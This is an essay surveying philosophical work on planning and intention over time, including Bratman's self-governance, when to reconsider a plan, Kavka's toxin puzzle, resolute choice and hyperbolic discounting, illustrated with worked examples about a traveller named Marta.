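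He then looks for counterparts in the life of one person. In his example, someone has an interview in the evening and expects to have little time to think during it. That afternoon she decides on a strategy for answering certain questions and works out some of the details. The interview goes as she expected, so she fills in the remaining details and follows the strategy.

| Condition | Two sisters cooking dinner | One candidate, afternoon and evening |
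|---|---|---|
| Interlocking intentions | Each intends that they cook dinner partly because both of them intend it | In the afternoon she intends to act through her evening intention; in the evening she intends to follow through on the afternoon's |
| Mutual responsiveness | Each intends that they adjust to one another as they carry out their intentions | At each time she intends her answers to fit what she intends at the other time |
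| Mesh of sub-plans | They intend their detailed plans to fit together, so that one doesn't fry the fish the other means to bake | She intends the details she adds in the evening to fit those she settled in the afternoon |
| Interdependence | Each rightly believes that her intention and her sister's depend on each other to last | In the afternoon she intends the strategy only because she expects to keep to it; in the evening she may know that she intends it only because she decided earlier |
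| Expected success | Each believes that they will cook dinner if they both keep their intentions | At both times she believes that she will follow the strategy if she keeps her intention |
| Openness | All of this is out in the open between them | At each stage she is in a position to know all of this |

Bratman calls the idea that the candidate acts "together" with herself a helpful metaphor, though he doesn't think she is literally two agents. He thinks the likeness partly explains why people care about governing their lives over time.

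The parallel is weakest on causation. If Marta's sister burns the fish, Marta changes her plan, and that change affects what her sister does next. The candidate's afternoon decision affects her evening, but nothing she does in the evening can affect her afternoon, though her expectation of the evening can. Bratman replies with the example of a cathedral that takes several generations to build. The masons who lay the foundations can influence those who raise the roof, but not the other way round, and yet they seem to be building it together. If so, acting together doesn't require influence in both directions.

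Nefsky and Tenenbaum raise a different doubt in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*. The candidate may simply keep one intention from the afternoon until she acts on it in the evening, in which case there is no second intention for the first to interlock with. Bratman himself says that her intention normally persists and that she updates it, so the talk of interlocking may be an elaborate way of describing one lasting state. This doubt applies less to the condition about sub-plans, because the details she adds in the evening are new and could clash with the old ones.

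The philosopher Edward McClennen also compared a person at different times to several people, but to people striking a bargain. Someone on a diet could hide the biscuits from herself, but she could save herself the trouble if she could rely on her evening self to keep to the morning's decision. McClennen therefore looked for a fair bargain between a person's "time-defined selves". Bratman replies that parties to a bargain respond to whether the others keep their side, and by the evening the morning self is no longer there to respond. The evening self might still honour the deal, as people honour promises to the dead, but she would need a reason other than what the morning self will do in return.

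### Expecting to agree later

Ferrero also objects that the bargain treats the two selves as having separate aims and finds a compromise that suits both, as if the dieter in the evening had no interest of her own in the diet. He thinks people's most important long projects depend on their having the same reasons throughout.

A person can plan for the distant future, but, as Ferrero (2022) points out, she can only act in the present. Marta will have to wait until May to do what she wants to do in May, except for anything she can set in motion now. In his 2008 paper, Ferrero distinguishes several ways in which present and future actions can combine. A bacterium may move at every moment towards the most sugar nearby, and so get steadily closer to the source without ever aiming at it. A driver may choose between two motorways by comparing the two whole journeys, but once she is on one, she can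 stay in her lane and follow the traffic without thinking about the comparison again.

Building an arch, by contrast, requires the builder to see at each step what the whole requires. If she stops before placing the keystone, she may have a heap of stones rather than most of an arch. Ferrero thinks the same is true of conversation. He imagines giving each of twelve temporal selves one sentence of a paragraph to say. If none of them understands the rest, only the paragraph's writer was making an argument.

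Ferrero calls activities like these internally unified. To carry one out, a person needs to expect that she will go on finding it worthwhile for her original reasons, or for reasons that develop sensibly from them. In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero (2012) turns this into a rational requirement. If Marta intends to carry out such an activity, she must believe that, as long as she has the ability and opportunity, she will freely continue to approve of it until it is finished. The requirement has a wide scope, so if she can't believe this, she can comply by giving up the intention.

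Suppose Marta expects that by May she won't care about seeing her sister, but will go to Lisbon because she can't bear to waste the fare. She may get there, but she has secured her own cooperation with an incentive unrelated to her reason for wanting to go. On Ferrero's view, relying on such an incentive undermines the unity of her action, much as being tied to the mast did for Ulysses.

Few people approve of their projects at every moment. Ferrero allows for this by treating constant approval as an ideal that people try to approach. They can use reminders and nudges, or leave a project dormant for a while, as long as they often enough continue it because they see its point. This makes the account more realistic but less definite, since he gives no way to tell how often is enough.

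### A story for a later self

The philosopher Edward Hinchman also thinks that intending differs from tying oneself to a mast. When Marta decides in March to go to Lisbon, she expects to find it reasonable in May to let that decision guide her. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman compares forming an intention to telling a story. Marta at the airport is a character in the story, and the audience is Marta at a later time, looking back on the whole trip. To form the intention, she has to expect that the story will make sense to that audience.

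This later Marta may be disappointed without anything being wrong with the story. If it rains all weekend, she may wish she had stayed at home. But she must not expect to regret having relied on her March decision at all. Hinchman (2016) calls such regret "trust-regret" in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*

The audience doesn't have to be the person Marta will become. Hinchman imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents for good, and who decides to spend a week with them first to show them how much she loves them. She knows she will permanently regret that week, but this doesn't stop her from intending it, because her story is for a self who could appreciate what she owed them, and the regret will come from someone who no longer can. This is a problem for any view on which the person's actual final attitude decides the matter. It is less of a problem for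 Ferrero, because the daughter will approve of the visit until it is over.

It is hard to say which imagined audience counts. If Marta can always imagine a later self who applauds, then requiring such an audience rules nothing out. Hinchman answers that the audience must continue to make sense of things in the way that informs the intention. This fits the visit to the parents well, but it gives less guidance to someone who expects parenthood or old age to change her values.

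Hinchman also separates having stable plans from governing oneself. An unwilling addict may make complicated plans to get his next dose and carry them out over several days. His plans refer back and forward in time and fit together, even if his addiction makes it doubtful that his actions are fully his own. Hinchman therefore doubts that people are under any "metaphysical imperative" to maintain their identity through time. In his view, a person who forms an intention *claims* to be someone who will stand by it, and holds herself accountable for that claim.

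### Whether there is a problem to solve

Nefsky and Tenenbaum think that some of these accounts answer an unnecessary question. They describe someone who decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch and gets one at noon. If she doesn't reconsider, she can seem to be an automaton obeying her earlier self, but if she always reconsiders, deciding at breakfast was pointless.

Velleman answers that her decision gives her later self a reason to follow through. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that she would then be eating the burrito partly to preserve her autonomy, although she chose it because it would be delicious. Giving someone a reason also doesn't guarantee her freedom, since a robber who threatens to kill her gives her an excellent reason to hand over her wallet.

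Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & Division of Deliberative Labor*, agrees that a decision must not simply cause a later action without any further thought. As Nefsky and Tenenbaum present his solution, people defer to an earlier decision when they are no better placed to decide now and would probably reach the same conclusion. But a woman who decided earlier to have a burrito for lunch meets neither condition if she knows better at noon what she feels like eating and often changes her mind about lunch. She still seems perfectly free when she keeps to the burrito.

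Their own solution is that she made the decision herself. The puzzle arises only if the woman at breakfast and the woman at noon are different people, and in that case the first couldn't have formed an intention for the second, only advised or pressured her. Deliberation also takes time, so if each moment belonged to a different agent, even a decision that a person acted on immediately would be partly someone else's.

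They add that people can manipulate themselves without any delay. For example, someone clearing up after dinner finds herself eating scraps off her guests' plates. As her right hand lifts the fork, she pours detergent over the food with her left. She restrains herself immediately, whereas Ulysses arranged his restraint in advance, so the difference between managing oneself and governing oneself doesn't depend on time passing.

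This convincingly answers the puzzle about the burrito, but it doesn't fully answer Bratman, who already accepts that there is only one agent and asks what more she needs to govern herself over time. Nefsky and Tenenbaum think she needs only a lasting outlook that supports each of her choices. *On self-governance over time* (2021) likewise grants that self-governance may support the demand for coherent plans at a single moment, but doubts that it can support demands over time.

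Bratman's case therefore depends partly on whether people care about governing their lives over time, a concern he also uses to explain willpower. Elijah Millgram, reviewing Bratman's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is sceptical that they do. He takes romance novels and thrillers as signs that many people long to be swept away by passion or events. He also points out that people have children, work for capricious employers and rearrange their days by phone. Some of this evidence is weak, because a person can enjoy a thriller without wanting to live in one, and many people plan to have children.

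Millgram's example of a battalion commander is harder to answer. The commander carries out other people's orders, and his superiors rightly expect him to make coherent plans for doing so. If he fails, he seems to make the same mistake as someone who bungles plans of her own, although he may not be governing himself whether he succeeds or fails. If so, the connections between plans can't matter only because they help people govern themselves. Ferrero's explanation is that without these connections, nobody could finish an arch or hold a conversation. This applies no matter who decided that the activity was worth doing, so it covers the commander too.

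## When a plan should be reconsidered

A builder who rethought an arch at every stone would never finish it, but she should stop if the ground starts sinking under one pillar. Cariani distinguishes between reconsidering a plan and revising it. Suppose a man has booked a train and a hotel in New York to see a Broadway musical, and then hears that one of his favourite artists is playing near his home in Washington. The first question is whether he should reopen the choice. If he does, and prefers the concert, he then has to work out what else to change, starting with the hotel. Philosophers have mostly argued about when to reconsider.

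Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, says that reopening a question involves considering options again that the person's plan had ruled out, and deliberating between them and the plan. Marta can therefore picture herself in Porto without reconsidering her plan for Lisbon.

People settle whether to reconsider a plan in three ways. Usually they do it without reflection, as when Marta reads about a music festival in Porto on the weekend of her trip and doesn't think about changing her plans. Sometimes they deliberate about whether to reconsider, as she would if she asked herself whether the festival was worth an evening's research. They may also follow a policy, such as never reconsidering travel plans after buying a ticket.

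If Marta learns that she can't get to Lisbon, she has to reconsider her plan to go, because she can't rationally intend what she believes she can't do. If she learns of another reason to go, she doesn't need to reconsider. Bratman is mainly interested in cases between these two, such as when someone arrives at the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them.

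### What reopening costs

Suppose Marta reads about the festival three weeks before her trip. She could keep her flights and take the train north, but looking into it would take an evening, which she values at €20. Switching would cost another €40 in lost deposits and trouble for the people she has arranged to meet. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Porto would be worth €100 more to her than Lisbon, and a 70 per cent chance that it would be no better. Her expected gain from reconsidering is 0.3 × (100 − 40) − 20 = −€2, so she should not reconsider.

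If the chance were 50 per cent, she could expect to gain €10 by reopening the plan. Even with a 30 per cent chance, reopening it would have been worthwhile in March, before she had booked a room or made arrangements with anyone. If switching had cost only €10 then, her expected gain would have been 0.3 × (100 − 10) − 20 = €7. Reopening a plan tends to become less worthwhile as other plans come to depend on it.

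Marta could find a better option and still be worse off for having looked. Suppose she spends the evening comparing destinations and finds that Porto is worth €50 more to her than her original plan. Switching costs €40, so she should now switch and gain €10. But the evening was worth €20 to her, so she ends up €10 worse off than if she hadn't looked. Cases like this support Bratman's claim that a plan can be worth keeping even when reconsidering it would lead someone to change it.

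### Habits of reconsideration

Marta can't do this sum for every piece of news, because estimating the chances takes thought too. Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits to decide when to reconsider, because they would get hopelessly stuck if they regularly deliberated about whether to deliberate.

Suppose she comes across a hundred items like the festival in a year. Switching would leave her €60 better off in ten cases, not counting the evening, and would gain her nothing in the other ninety. Suppose also that she could always tell which items deserved an evening, but that each judgment took €5 worth of attention.

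| What Marta does | Evenings spent | Gains from switching | Cost of thinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopens her plans every time | 100 | €600 | €2,000 | −€1,400 |
| Never reopens them | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Works out each time whether to reopen them | 10 | €600 | €700 | −€100 |
| Has a habit that catches eight of the ten chances, with twelve false alarms | 20 | €480 | €400 | +€80 |

The habit of making a quick check does best, even though it goes wrong fourteen times. Cariani points out that any such check must be imperfect, since one that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

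Bratman therefore judges unreflective cases by the person's habits. Leaving a plan alone is rational if it shows habits of reconsideration that are reasonable for her to have. Habits are reasonable if their expected long-run effect on satisfying her rational desires is good enough. When Marta turns the page on one of the two chances that her habit misses, she loses €40, but she hasn't been irrational. The long-run effects include how other people respond to her habits. If her sister makes more plans with her because she rarely changes them, a firmer habit than the table supports may be worth having.

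### Unstable surroundings

The table is also based on the assumption that most news doesn't matter. In a region with frequent strikes and storms, 80 items in 100 might be worth acting on. Marta would then gain €2,800 by reopening her plans every time. She would gain only €2,500 if her habit led her to reconsider for 64 of those 80 items and for three that didn't matter. Cariani describes simulations with a similar result. Programs that constantly reconsidered did best when their surroundings changed fast, while programs that never reconsidered did best when they changed slowly.

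Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that planners in unstable surroundings need a norm of plasticity as well as one of stability. They should be ready to modify their plans as conditions change, by deliberately leaving some of the means open and keeping alternatives in mind. In his example, a businessman named Mark prepares his company for a merger without considering anything else. Mark reorganises the staff and pays for advertising, and then the other company leaves for a better offer.

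Makowski uses Mark's case to challenge Bratman's reasons for favouring stability. Bratman says that acting on a plan often makes it more sensible to continue, but each step Mark took increased his losses. Bratman also stresses that reconsidering takes time and effort, but a good plan can allow for this in advance. Even if people habitually leave plans alone, they also have some skill at finding substitutes.

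Bratman's theory can already accommodate much of this. In one of Makowski's examples, a traveller who wants to see Asia replaces Japan with Singapore after a tsunami. He keeps the general part of his plan and changes the specific part, as Marta did when she took a cab because the buses had stopped. Makowski has a stronger point about a case that Bratman set aside, in which someone caught in an earthquake abandons his plan to play bridge that evening without reconsidering it. The person is surely right not to reconsider, so a theory of when to reconsider plans doesn't fully explain how people sensibly drop them.

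### Rule worship

Suppose Marta's sister calls to say that she now has to be in Porto that weekend and has a room there with a spare bed. Marta can see without an evening of research that Lisbon would be worse without her sister. But she has a habit of ignoring news about other cities, and it has served her well for years. Should she ignore this news too?

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised this kind of difficulty for the form of utilitarianism that justifies practices such as promising by their good results. Smart thought that keeping a promise to a dying man on a desert island would be "superstitious rule-worship" if breaking it would have the best results. Marta's loyalty to her habit looks just as superstitious if she values the habit only for what it brings her.

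Bratman answers by letting habits of reconsideration settle only the less clear cases. If it is obvious to Marta that reopening the question would be worthwhile, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she has to reopen it, just as she would if she had learned that she couldn't go. Bratman calls his theory two-tier because it judges habits by their results and particular cases by the habits, and under this restriction the second tier doesn't apply to cases like the phone call. He could have answered instead that any good habit of reconsideration includes an exception for obvious cases, but he doesn't rely on this because a habit without exceptions might have better results in the long run.

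He applies the restriction to people because a reflective person has to justify both her habits and what she does on a given day. He thinks a programmer designing a planning machine doesn't have this problem and can build in whichever rule works best overall, with or without an exception for obvious cases.

One reply is that the stability of plans needs much less explanation than this. Any reasoner whose thinking takes time has to deal with some questions before others, and a settled question is not urgent. On this view, Marta keeps her plan because she is busy thinking about something else, and the plan's stability is a by-product of the order in which she considers questions. Noticing that a habit is about to do harm also takes thought, and both people and machines may notice too late, so Bratman's contrast between them is less sharp.

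But scheduling doesn't answer Smart's objection, because the phone call has already got Marta's attention. Scheduling also explains only why she doesn't reconsider a question she has settled. Once she starts reconsidering it, the order in which she thinks about things gives her no reason to favour her earlier answer.

### Sartre's young man

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. Bratman, developing a problem that he credits to Broome, supposes that the young man decides to stay, later reconsiders, and decides to fight. The young man can't compare the two options, so he doesn't think that fighting is better or that they are equally good. Each decision expresses something he values, so he seems to govern himself each time. But he could change his mind again next week for reasons just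 as good, a pattern Bratman calls "shuffling".

Suppose the young man has already reopened the question, and nobody has come to depend on his first decision. Then the effort of rethinking can't explain what is wrong with shuffling. If he has still made a mistake, there must be a norm of persistence that doesn't come from the benefits of leaving plans alone.

Bratman proposed such a norm, which Ferrero quotes. Under it, a person is irrational if she intends to do something, remains confident throughout that her grounds adequately support that intention, and yet abandons it when the time comes. The young man violates this norm because he never stops thinking that loyalty to his mother is an adequate reason to stay. He wouldn't violate it if he left after learning that she no longer needed him.

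In his later work, Bratman defends persistence by appealing to self-governance over time, which he thinks a self-governing planner cares about for its own sake. If the young man cares about governing his life over time, his decision to stay gives him some reason to stay that he wouldn't otherwise have had. Bratman also considers two simpler explanations. People may value steadfastness, but this sounds like a preference for tidiness. Or they may not want their earlier efforts to have been in vain, but the young man may have made no effort beyond deciding.

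The young man's concern with governing his own life over time may not settle whether he should stay, because two options that a person can't compare often remain incomparable when one improves a little. His other concerns may also outweigh this one, and Bratman accepts Sartre's thought that sometimes a new project "rises on" the ruins of the old one. The young man can still leave, but he then governs his life over time somewhat less, like the law student who switches subjects without a conclusive reason.

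### Whether there is a norm of persistence

Broome requires much less of the young man. As Altner presents Broome's view, the only fault peculiar to intentions over time is forgetting them, and the young man hasn't forgotten his. Altner objects that Broome then can't explain how anyone settles a choice between incomparable options by an act of will, because the decision would hold only until the person next thought about it.

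Altner proposes instead, roughly, that a person should reconsider in light of new information if and only if it would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. The young man has learned nothing new, so he should not reconsider. This works well for him but less well for Marta. She would have chosen Porto if she had known in March that it would be €50 better, so by this test she should reconsider now, although she would lose by doing so. Altner deliberately leaves such practical disadvantages aside, but they are often what a person most needs to consider.

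Ferrero compares an intention kept in memory to a summary of earlier deliberation. If a person has little time to think and no reason to believe she could improve on her earlier conclusion, it is irrational for her to drop the intention. But Ferrero allows her to replace it with one she thinks equally well supported, so the young man may switch.

Ferrero objects that Bratman's stricter norm amounts to "practical conservatism". If the reasons clearly favour a plan, they already require the person to stick to it, and the norm adds nothing. If the reasons were balanced at first, acting on the plan usually tips them, as buying a ticket for the second weekend did for Marta. The norm therefore makes a difference only when a decision leaves the options as balanced as before. Someone who sticks to a plan in that situation only because of what she has already spent commits the sunk-cost fallacy. Ferrero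 allows that a general policy against constant switching may be sensible, because switching wastes time, but such a policy would permit exceptions.

Ferrero's objection is strong, because pure cases of this kind rarely last. A month after the young man decides to stay, his mother will probably be relying on him. Before payday, Marta could switch every morning between her two equally good weekends, and if she settled on one by Thursday, it is hard to see what she would have done wrong.

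In *Diachronic Incontinence is a Problem in Moral Philosophy*, Paul argues that Bratman shows only that many planners often have a reason to stick to their intentions, not that every planner always has one. Tenenbaum wants intentions to play a far more modest role in practical rationality. He denies that any basic norm forbids reconsidering in a particular case, and holds that people only have to avoid reconsidering too much.

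Paul replies that people often lapse on many more than two nights. The best way to avoid too many lapses may be to treat every lapse as a mistake, even if that principle is stricter than anyone can justify. This is psychologically plausible, but Smart's objection arises again, because a person who knows the principle is too strict may wonder why she should follow it tonight.

One of Tenenbaum's own examples poses a bigger problem for his view. A coward who knows himself well gives up each of his ends as soon as the means frighten him. He never intends an end while refusing the means, so his plans are coherent at every moment, yet he is clearly bad at pursuing ends. Tenenbaum calls this a defect of the will, not a breach of any principle. Paul thinks a norm of persistence would explain the defect better, because it would let us criticise the coward's changes of mind without judging which of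 his ends were worth having.

### Deaf to new reasons

Persistence also has a moral risk. *Good intentions and the road to hell* (Paul, 2017) describes Professor Plum, who cares deeply about his academic work. He has a policy of not interfering with his colleagues' academic freedom, and has resolved to write a lot this semester and stay out of department gossip. When he hears ambiguous evidence that a colleague is behaving inappropriately towards female students, it never crosses his mind to do anything. He also requires his graduate students to attend an expensive conference and evening events in bars, without noticing how unfair this is to students who can't afford it and to women, whom people at such events tend to treat differently.

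Plum cares about injustice and notices it outside work, but his plans and policies have kept some options out of his deliberation, as Bratman says they should. Many philosophers would excuse him if he was never aware that he might be doing wrong. Paul argues that theories like Bratman's make this excuse hard to accept. If governing oneself partly means not considering certain options, then Plum's failure to consider them was his own doing. She leaves open whether to blame Plum or reject the theories, but she thinks the conflict between self-governance and moral attention casts doubt on using self-governance to justify norms of rationality.

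Bratman's restriction on habits doesn't help here, because it requires people to reopen a question when doing so would obviously be worthwhile, and nothing about the colleague or the conference is obvious to Plum. He might do better to review his policies once a year with someone who doesn't share them, whether or not anything seems wrong.

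## Whether a past plan can justify acting against present preference

Sartre's young man never thought that one option was better than the other. But on the day before her flight, Marta is tired and would rather stay at home. Nothing else has changed since March. If her decision still counts in favour of going, it has to count against a clear preference. Philosophers often approach this question through an invented case in which a person gains nothing by doing what she planned.

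### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes an offer from an eccentric billionaire. Suppose he makes it to Marta. He shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she has every reason to trust will check her intention then. If she has the intention, the money will reach her account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she can then change her mind and keep it.

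Marta would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars, but her first idea is to intend to drink the toxin and then not drink it. If that is her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink it, and at most, as Kavka puts it, she intends to intend.

She then decides to drink, since the money is worth a day's illness. But by ten o'clock the money will either be in her account or not, and nothing she drinks in the afternoon can change that. She can already see that when the time comes she will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. She therefore expects not to drink, and so she again loses her intention to drink.

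The contract forbids her from solving the problem by giving herself another reason to drink, such as a legal agreement to hand all her money to her least favourite political party if she doesn't. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the terms. As midnight approaches, she can only tell herself that she will drink it, which isn't the same as intending to.

Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than an inner command that people can issue whenever it would benefit them. People can no more intend whatever they like than believe whatever they like. This usually causes no problem, because the reasons for intending to do something are also reasons for doing it. Marta, for example, intended to go to Lisbon because of what she would find there. But the billionaire has given her an enormous reason to intend to drink and no reason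 to drink.

### Three ways of choosing over time

A more ordinary conflict between plans and preferences arises when a reward comes close. Suppose Marta can have a reward worth 40 units on day 10 or one worth 100 on day 12. She discounts later rewards hyperbolically, so the present value of a reward is V = A/(1 + kD), where A is what it would be worth immediately, D is the delay, and k, which measures her impatience, is 1 per day.

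On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 40/11 = 3.6 to her and the larger one 100/13 = 7.7, so she plans to wait for the larger. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 40 and the larger one only 100/3 = 33.3. Her preference reverses about eight hours before she can take the smaller reward, although she has learned nothing new.

This wouldn't happen if she discounted exponentially, as standard economic models assume, so that each day's delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage. At 20 per cent a day, the larger reward would be worth 1.6 times as much as the smaller one on both day 0 and day 10. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has long argued that hyperbolic curves describe people better. In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), he cites experiments that found such curves in several species, but also studies in which exponential curves better fitted the financial choices of about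 half of adults. He thinks those adults learned to compensate for inborn impatience.

Marta could deal with the reversal in three ways. As a myopic chooser, she would adopt whatever plan looks best at the time, without asking whether she will carry it out. As a sophisticated chooser, she would predict her later preferences and adopt the best plan she can expect to carry out. As a resolute chooser, she would carry out a plan because it was the best one to adopt, even if she later prefers to depart from it.

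Suppose that on day 0 Marta can cancel the smaller reward by giving up 10 units of the larger one. If she is sophisticated, she will do so, because the remaining 90 units on day 12 are worth 6.9 to her on day 0, and otherwise she expects to end up with the smaller reward, which is worth 3.6.

| Chooser | 40 on day 10 or 100 on day 12 | The toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to wait, then takes 40 | Sincerely intends to drink, collects the million, then doesn't drink |
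| Sophisticated | Pays to cancel the smaller reward and gets 90 | Foresees that she won't drink, can't intend to, and gets nothing |
| Resolute | Waits and gets 100 | Collects the million and drinks |

The myopic chooser does best in the toxin case, but only if she doesn't think about the next afternoon before midnight. Among people who think ahead, the resolute chooser does better in both cases.

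### The case for being resolute

That advantage is central to the case for resolute choice. McClennen (1993), who defends resolute choice, argues in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that the standard theory lets people treat a rule only as a "maxim" for choice, not as a real constraint, and so leaves them with a second-best outcome. The sophisticated Marta, for example, ends up with 90 units because she has to spend 10 on protecting herself from herself.

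McClennen, who compared a person at different times to people striking a bargain, also thinks the later self can benefit. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he thinks the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice gives the best outcome within the person's life. In Marta's case, if she couldn't rely on herself, she would have cancelled the smaller reward, and on day 10 she would expect 90 units, worth 90/3 = 30 to her then. As a resolute chooser, she expects 100 units, worth 33.3. Even by her standards on day 10, being resolute is better than having had to cancel the smaller reward.

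*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) starts with a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, doesn't care about his neighbour, and has no reputation to protect. Once his own crops are in, returning the help would only leave him worse off. His neighbour sees this and won't help him, so both harvest alone. A sincere assurance from the first farmer would solve the problem, but he can't sincerely assure anyone that he will do what he expects to have no good reason to do.

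Gauthier concludes that rational people can't always choose the action with the best consequences from then on. He proposes to assess ways of deliberating by how well a person's life goes if she uses them, counting the actions they make possible as well as the actions they lead to. The farmer gets his neighbour's help if he takes his assurances seriously when he deliberates, and Marta, deliberating in the same way, can intend to drink and become a millionaire. In the afternoon she considers only what is compatible with her intention, so she drinks.

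This doesn't commit people to carrying out every foolish plan. As Macintosh (2022) summarises Gauthier's view, a rational person won't carry out an intention if she expects to end up worse off than if she had never formed it. Someone who offers $100 for a thing he could have had for $50 should still pay if it is worth $100 to him. But if he promises to meet a friend whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, he can break the promise. Marta's plan easily meets Gauthier's condition, since she is better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than with neither.

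### Nothing left to gain

A critic can accept all this about midnight and still object that having benefited from intending to drink the toxin doesn't seem to give Marta a reason to drink it in the afternoon. By then she has the money, so she will be rich and well if she pours the toxin away, and rich and ill if she drinks it. The same objection applies to McClennen's argument. On day 10 Marta is better off than if she had committed herself in advance, but she didn't, so she can still have the 40 units.

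The critic can also agree that Marta should try to become someone who would drink the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells Derek Parfit's story of a man who, when a robber breaks into his house, takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. Perhaps drinking the toxin would likewise be irrational, even if Marta was rational to make herself someone who would drink it.

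Gauthier replies that on this view a rational person has to outwit her own rationality to get what she wants. He admits that the view involves no contradiction, but sees no reason to accept it when another account of rationality avoids the problem. He also points out that the critic would approve of Marta spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer to release the toxin in the morning, if this satisfied the billionaire. If that is worth a million dollars, making up her mind is surely better, because it saves her a miserable night. This argument shows again that resolute people do better, which the critic never denied, but not that each thing they do is rational.

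Gauthier accepts that later knowledge can sometimes justify abandoning a plan. He once defended carrying out a failed threat if making it had been rational, and he applied this view to nuclear deterrence. By 1994 he had changed his mind, because someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if she had never made it. He thinks later knowledge releases her from the threat but doesn't release Marta from drinking, because the threat's failure shows that the plan was a mistake, whereas Marta's plan has gone exactly as she hoped.

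However, Gauthier also allows a person to carry out a failed threat if doing so is part of a policy that has benefited her overall. Parfit (2001) imagines someone who is disposed to ignore threats and who would have died some time ago without that disposition. Someone now threatens to blow him to pieces unless he gives up a coconut. Since the disposition has already done him more good than it will do him harm in the future, Gauthier's view implies that he should keep the coconut and die. Parfit grants that such a view has some appeal for promises. But the coconut case makes it hard to believe that past benefits can justify accepting a harm now, and the toxin case differs mainly in that the harm is smaller.

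Bratman asks whether a person would later regret departing from her plan, and he also disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin puzzle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many who find drinking the toxin absurd object to Gauthier's and McClennen's views because they imply that drinking it is rational.

### How an intention could change what is rational

Defenders of drinking therefore need to explain how forming an intention can make an action rational when it wasn't before. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff 2002) compares four explanations, using a smaller example from the philosopher Howard Sobel. Sobel imagines offering someone a nickel now to intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. It seems that a rational person could earn the nickel, although handing over the pencil is a slight bother and brings her nothing more.

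A reductive account treats an intention as a desire stronger than any competing desire, perhaps combined with a belief. On this account, anyone who intends to hand over the pencil already wants to. Mintoff sets the account aside because he has argued against it elsewhere.

On a constraint account, deciding to do something makes a person unable to do anything else. Mintoff objects that such an inability isn't an intention. If Marta could make herself unable to refuse the toxin, drinking it would not be an intentional action, so it would be neither rational nor irrational.

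An indirection account holds that the intention changes what the person prefers. She may value steadfastness, or she may not want to waste preparations she has made. Mintoff replies that a taste for steadfastness could keep a driver on one of two equally good roads after the other had improved slightly, even if he could switch without any loss. Preparations can explain why someone who has paid hotel deposits now has more reason to take a holiday, but that added reason isn't always decisive. Neither explanation applies to Kavka's toxin case, because drinking the toxin needs no preparation and Kavka stipulates that the person takes no special pride in keeping promises to herself.

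That leaves Gauthier's commitment account, on which an intention can itself be a reason to act. Sobel thinks this is magic, because it lets a person make an action rational "just like that" by intending it. Mintoff thinks the failure of the other accounts is a good reason to take this one seriously, but he leaves its defence for another occasion.

His argument by elimination works only if intentions make such actions rational. Kavka can accept that people could earn the nickel, since he denies only that they can intend something they have no reason to do and *substantial* reasons not to do. Mintoff's other example, in which someone accepts thirty dollars in advance to mow a lawn while its owner is away for ten weeks, is harder for Kavka because people sincerely make such agreements. But most of them probably think they owe the owner the work, whereas Marta owes the billionaire nothing.

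### Treating four choices as one

Marta might wait for the larger reward on day 10 even if her plan gives her no special reason to. Ainslie (2012) argues in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that she can do so by seeing her choice as one of a series.

Suppose she will face the same choice four times, at intervals of ten days. On day 10, taking the smaller reward every time is worth 40 + 3.6 + 1.9 + 1.3 = 46.8. Taking the larger one every time is worth 33.3 + 7.7 + 4.3 + 3.0 = 48.4. If she treats the four choices as one, she now prefers to wait. With only three choices, she would still prefer the smaller rewards, by 45.5 to 45.4.

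Bundling works because hyperbolic curves are steep at short delays and flatter at long ones. Only today's small reward benefits from being immediate, and in all the later choices the person values the larger reward more. Bundling identical choices can't change an exponential discounter's preference, because the larger reward is worth the same multiple of the smaller one in every pair.

Ainslie describes an experiment in which Kirby and Guastello (2001) offered students five choices between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. Students who made all five choices at once were more likely to choose the larger sums than students who made them one at a time. The researchers found the same pattern with slices of pizza. In a later experiment by Ainslie and Monterosso, rats also waited more often for the larger amount of sugar water when they had to choose for three trials at once.

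Outside the laboratory, Marta can't usually make all four choices at once, and she will be free to choose again on day 20. Ainslie proposes that she treats today's choice as a test case. If she takes the 40 units, she will have less reason to expect herself to wait next time, and if she doesn't expect to wait in future, she has little reason to wait today. Losing confidence in herself is enough of a deterrent that her later self doesn't have to punish her for giving in, as a party to an ordinary bargain would.

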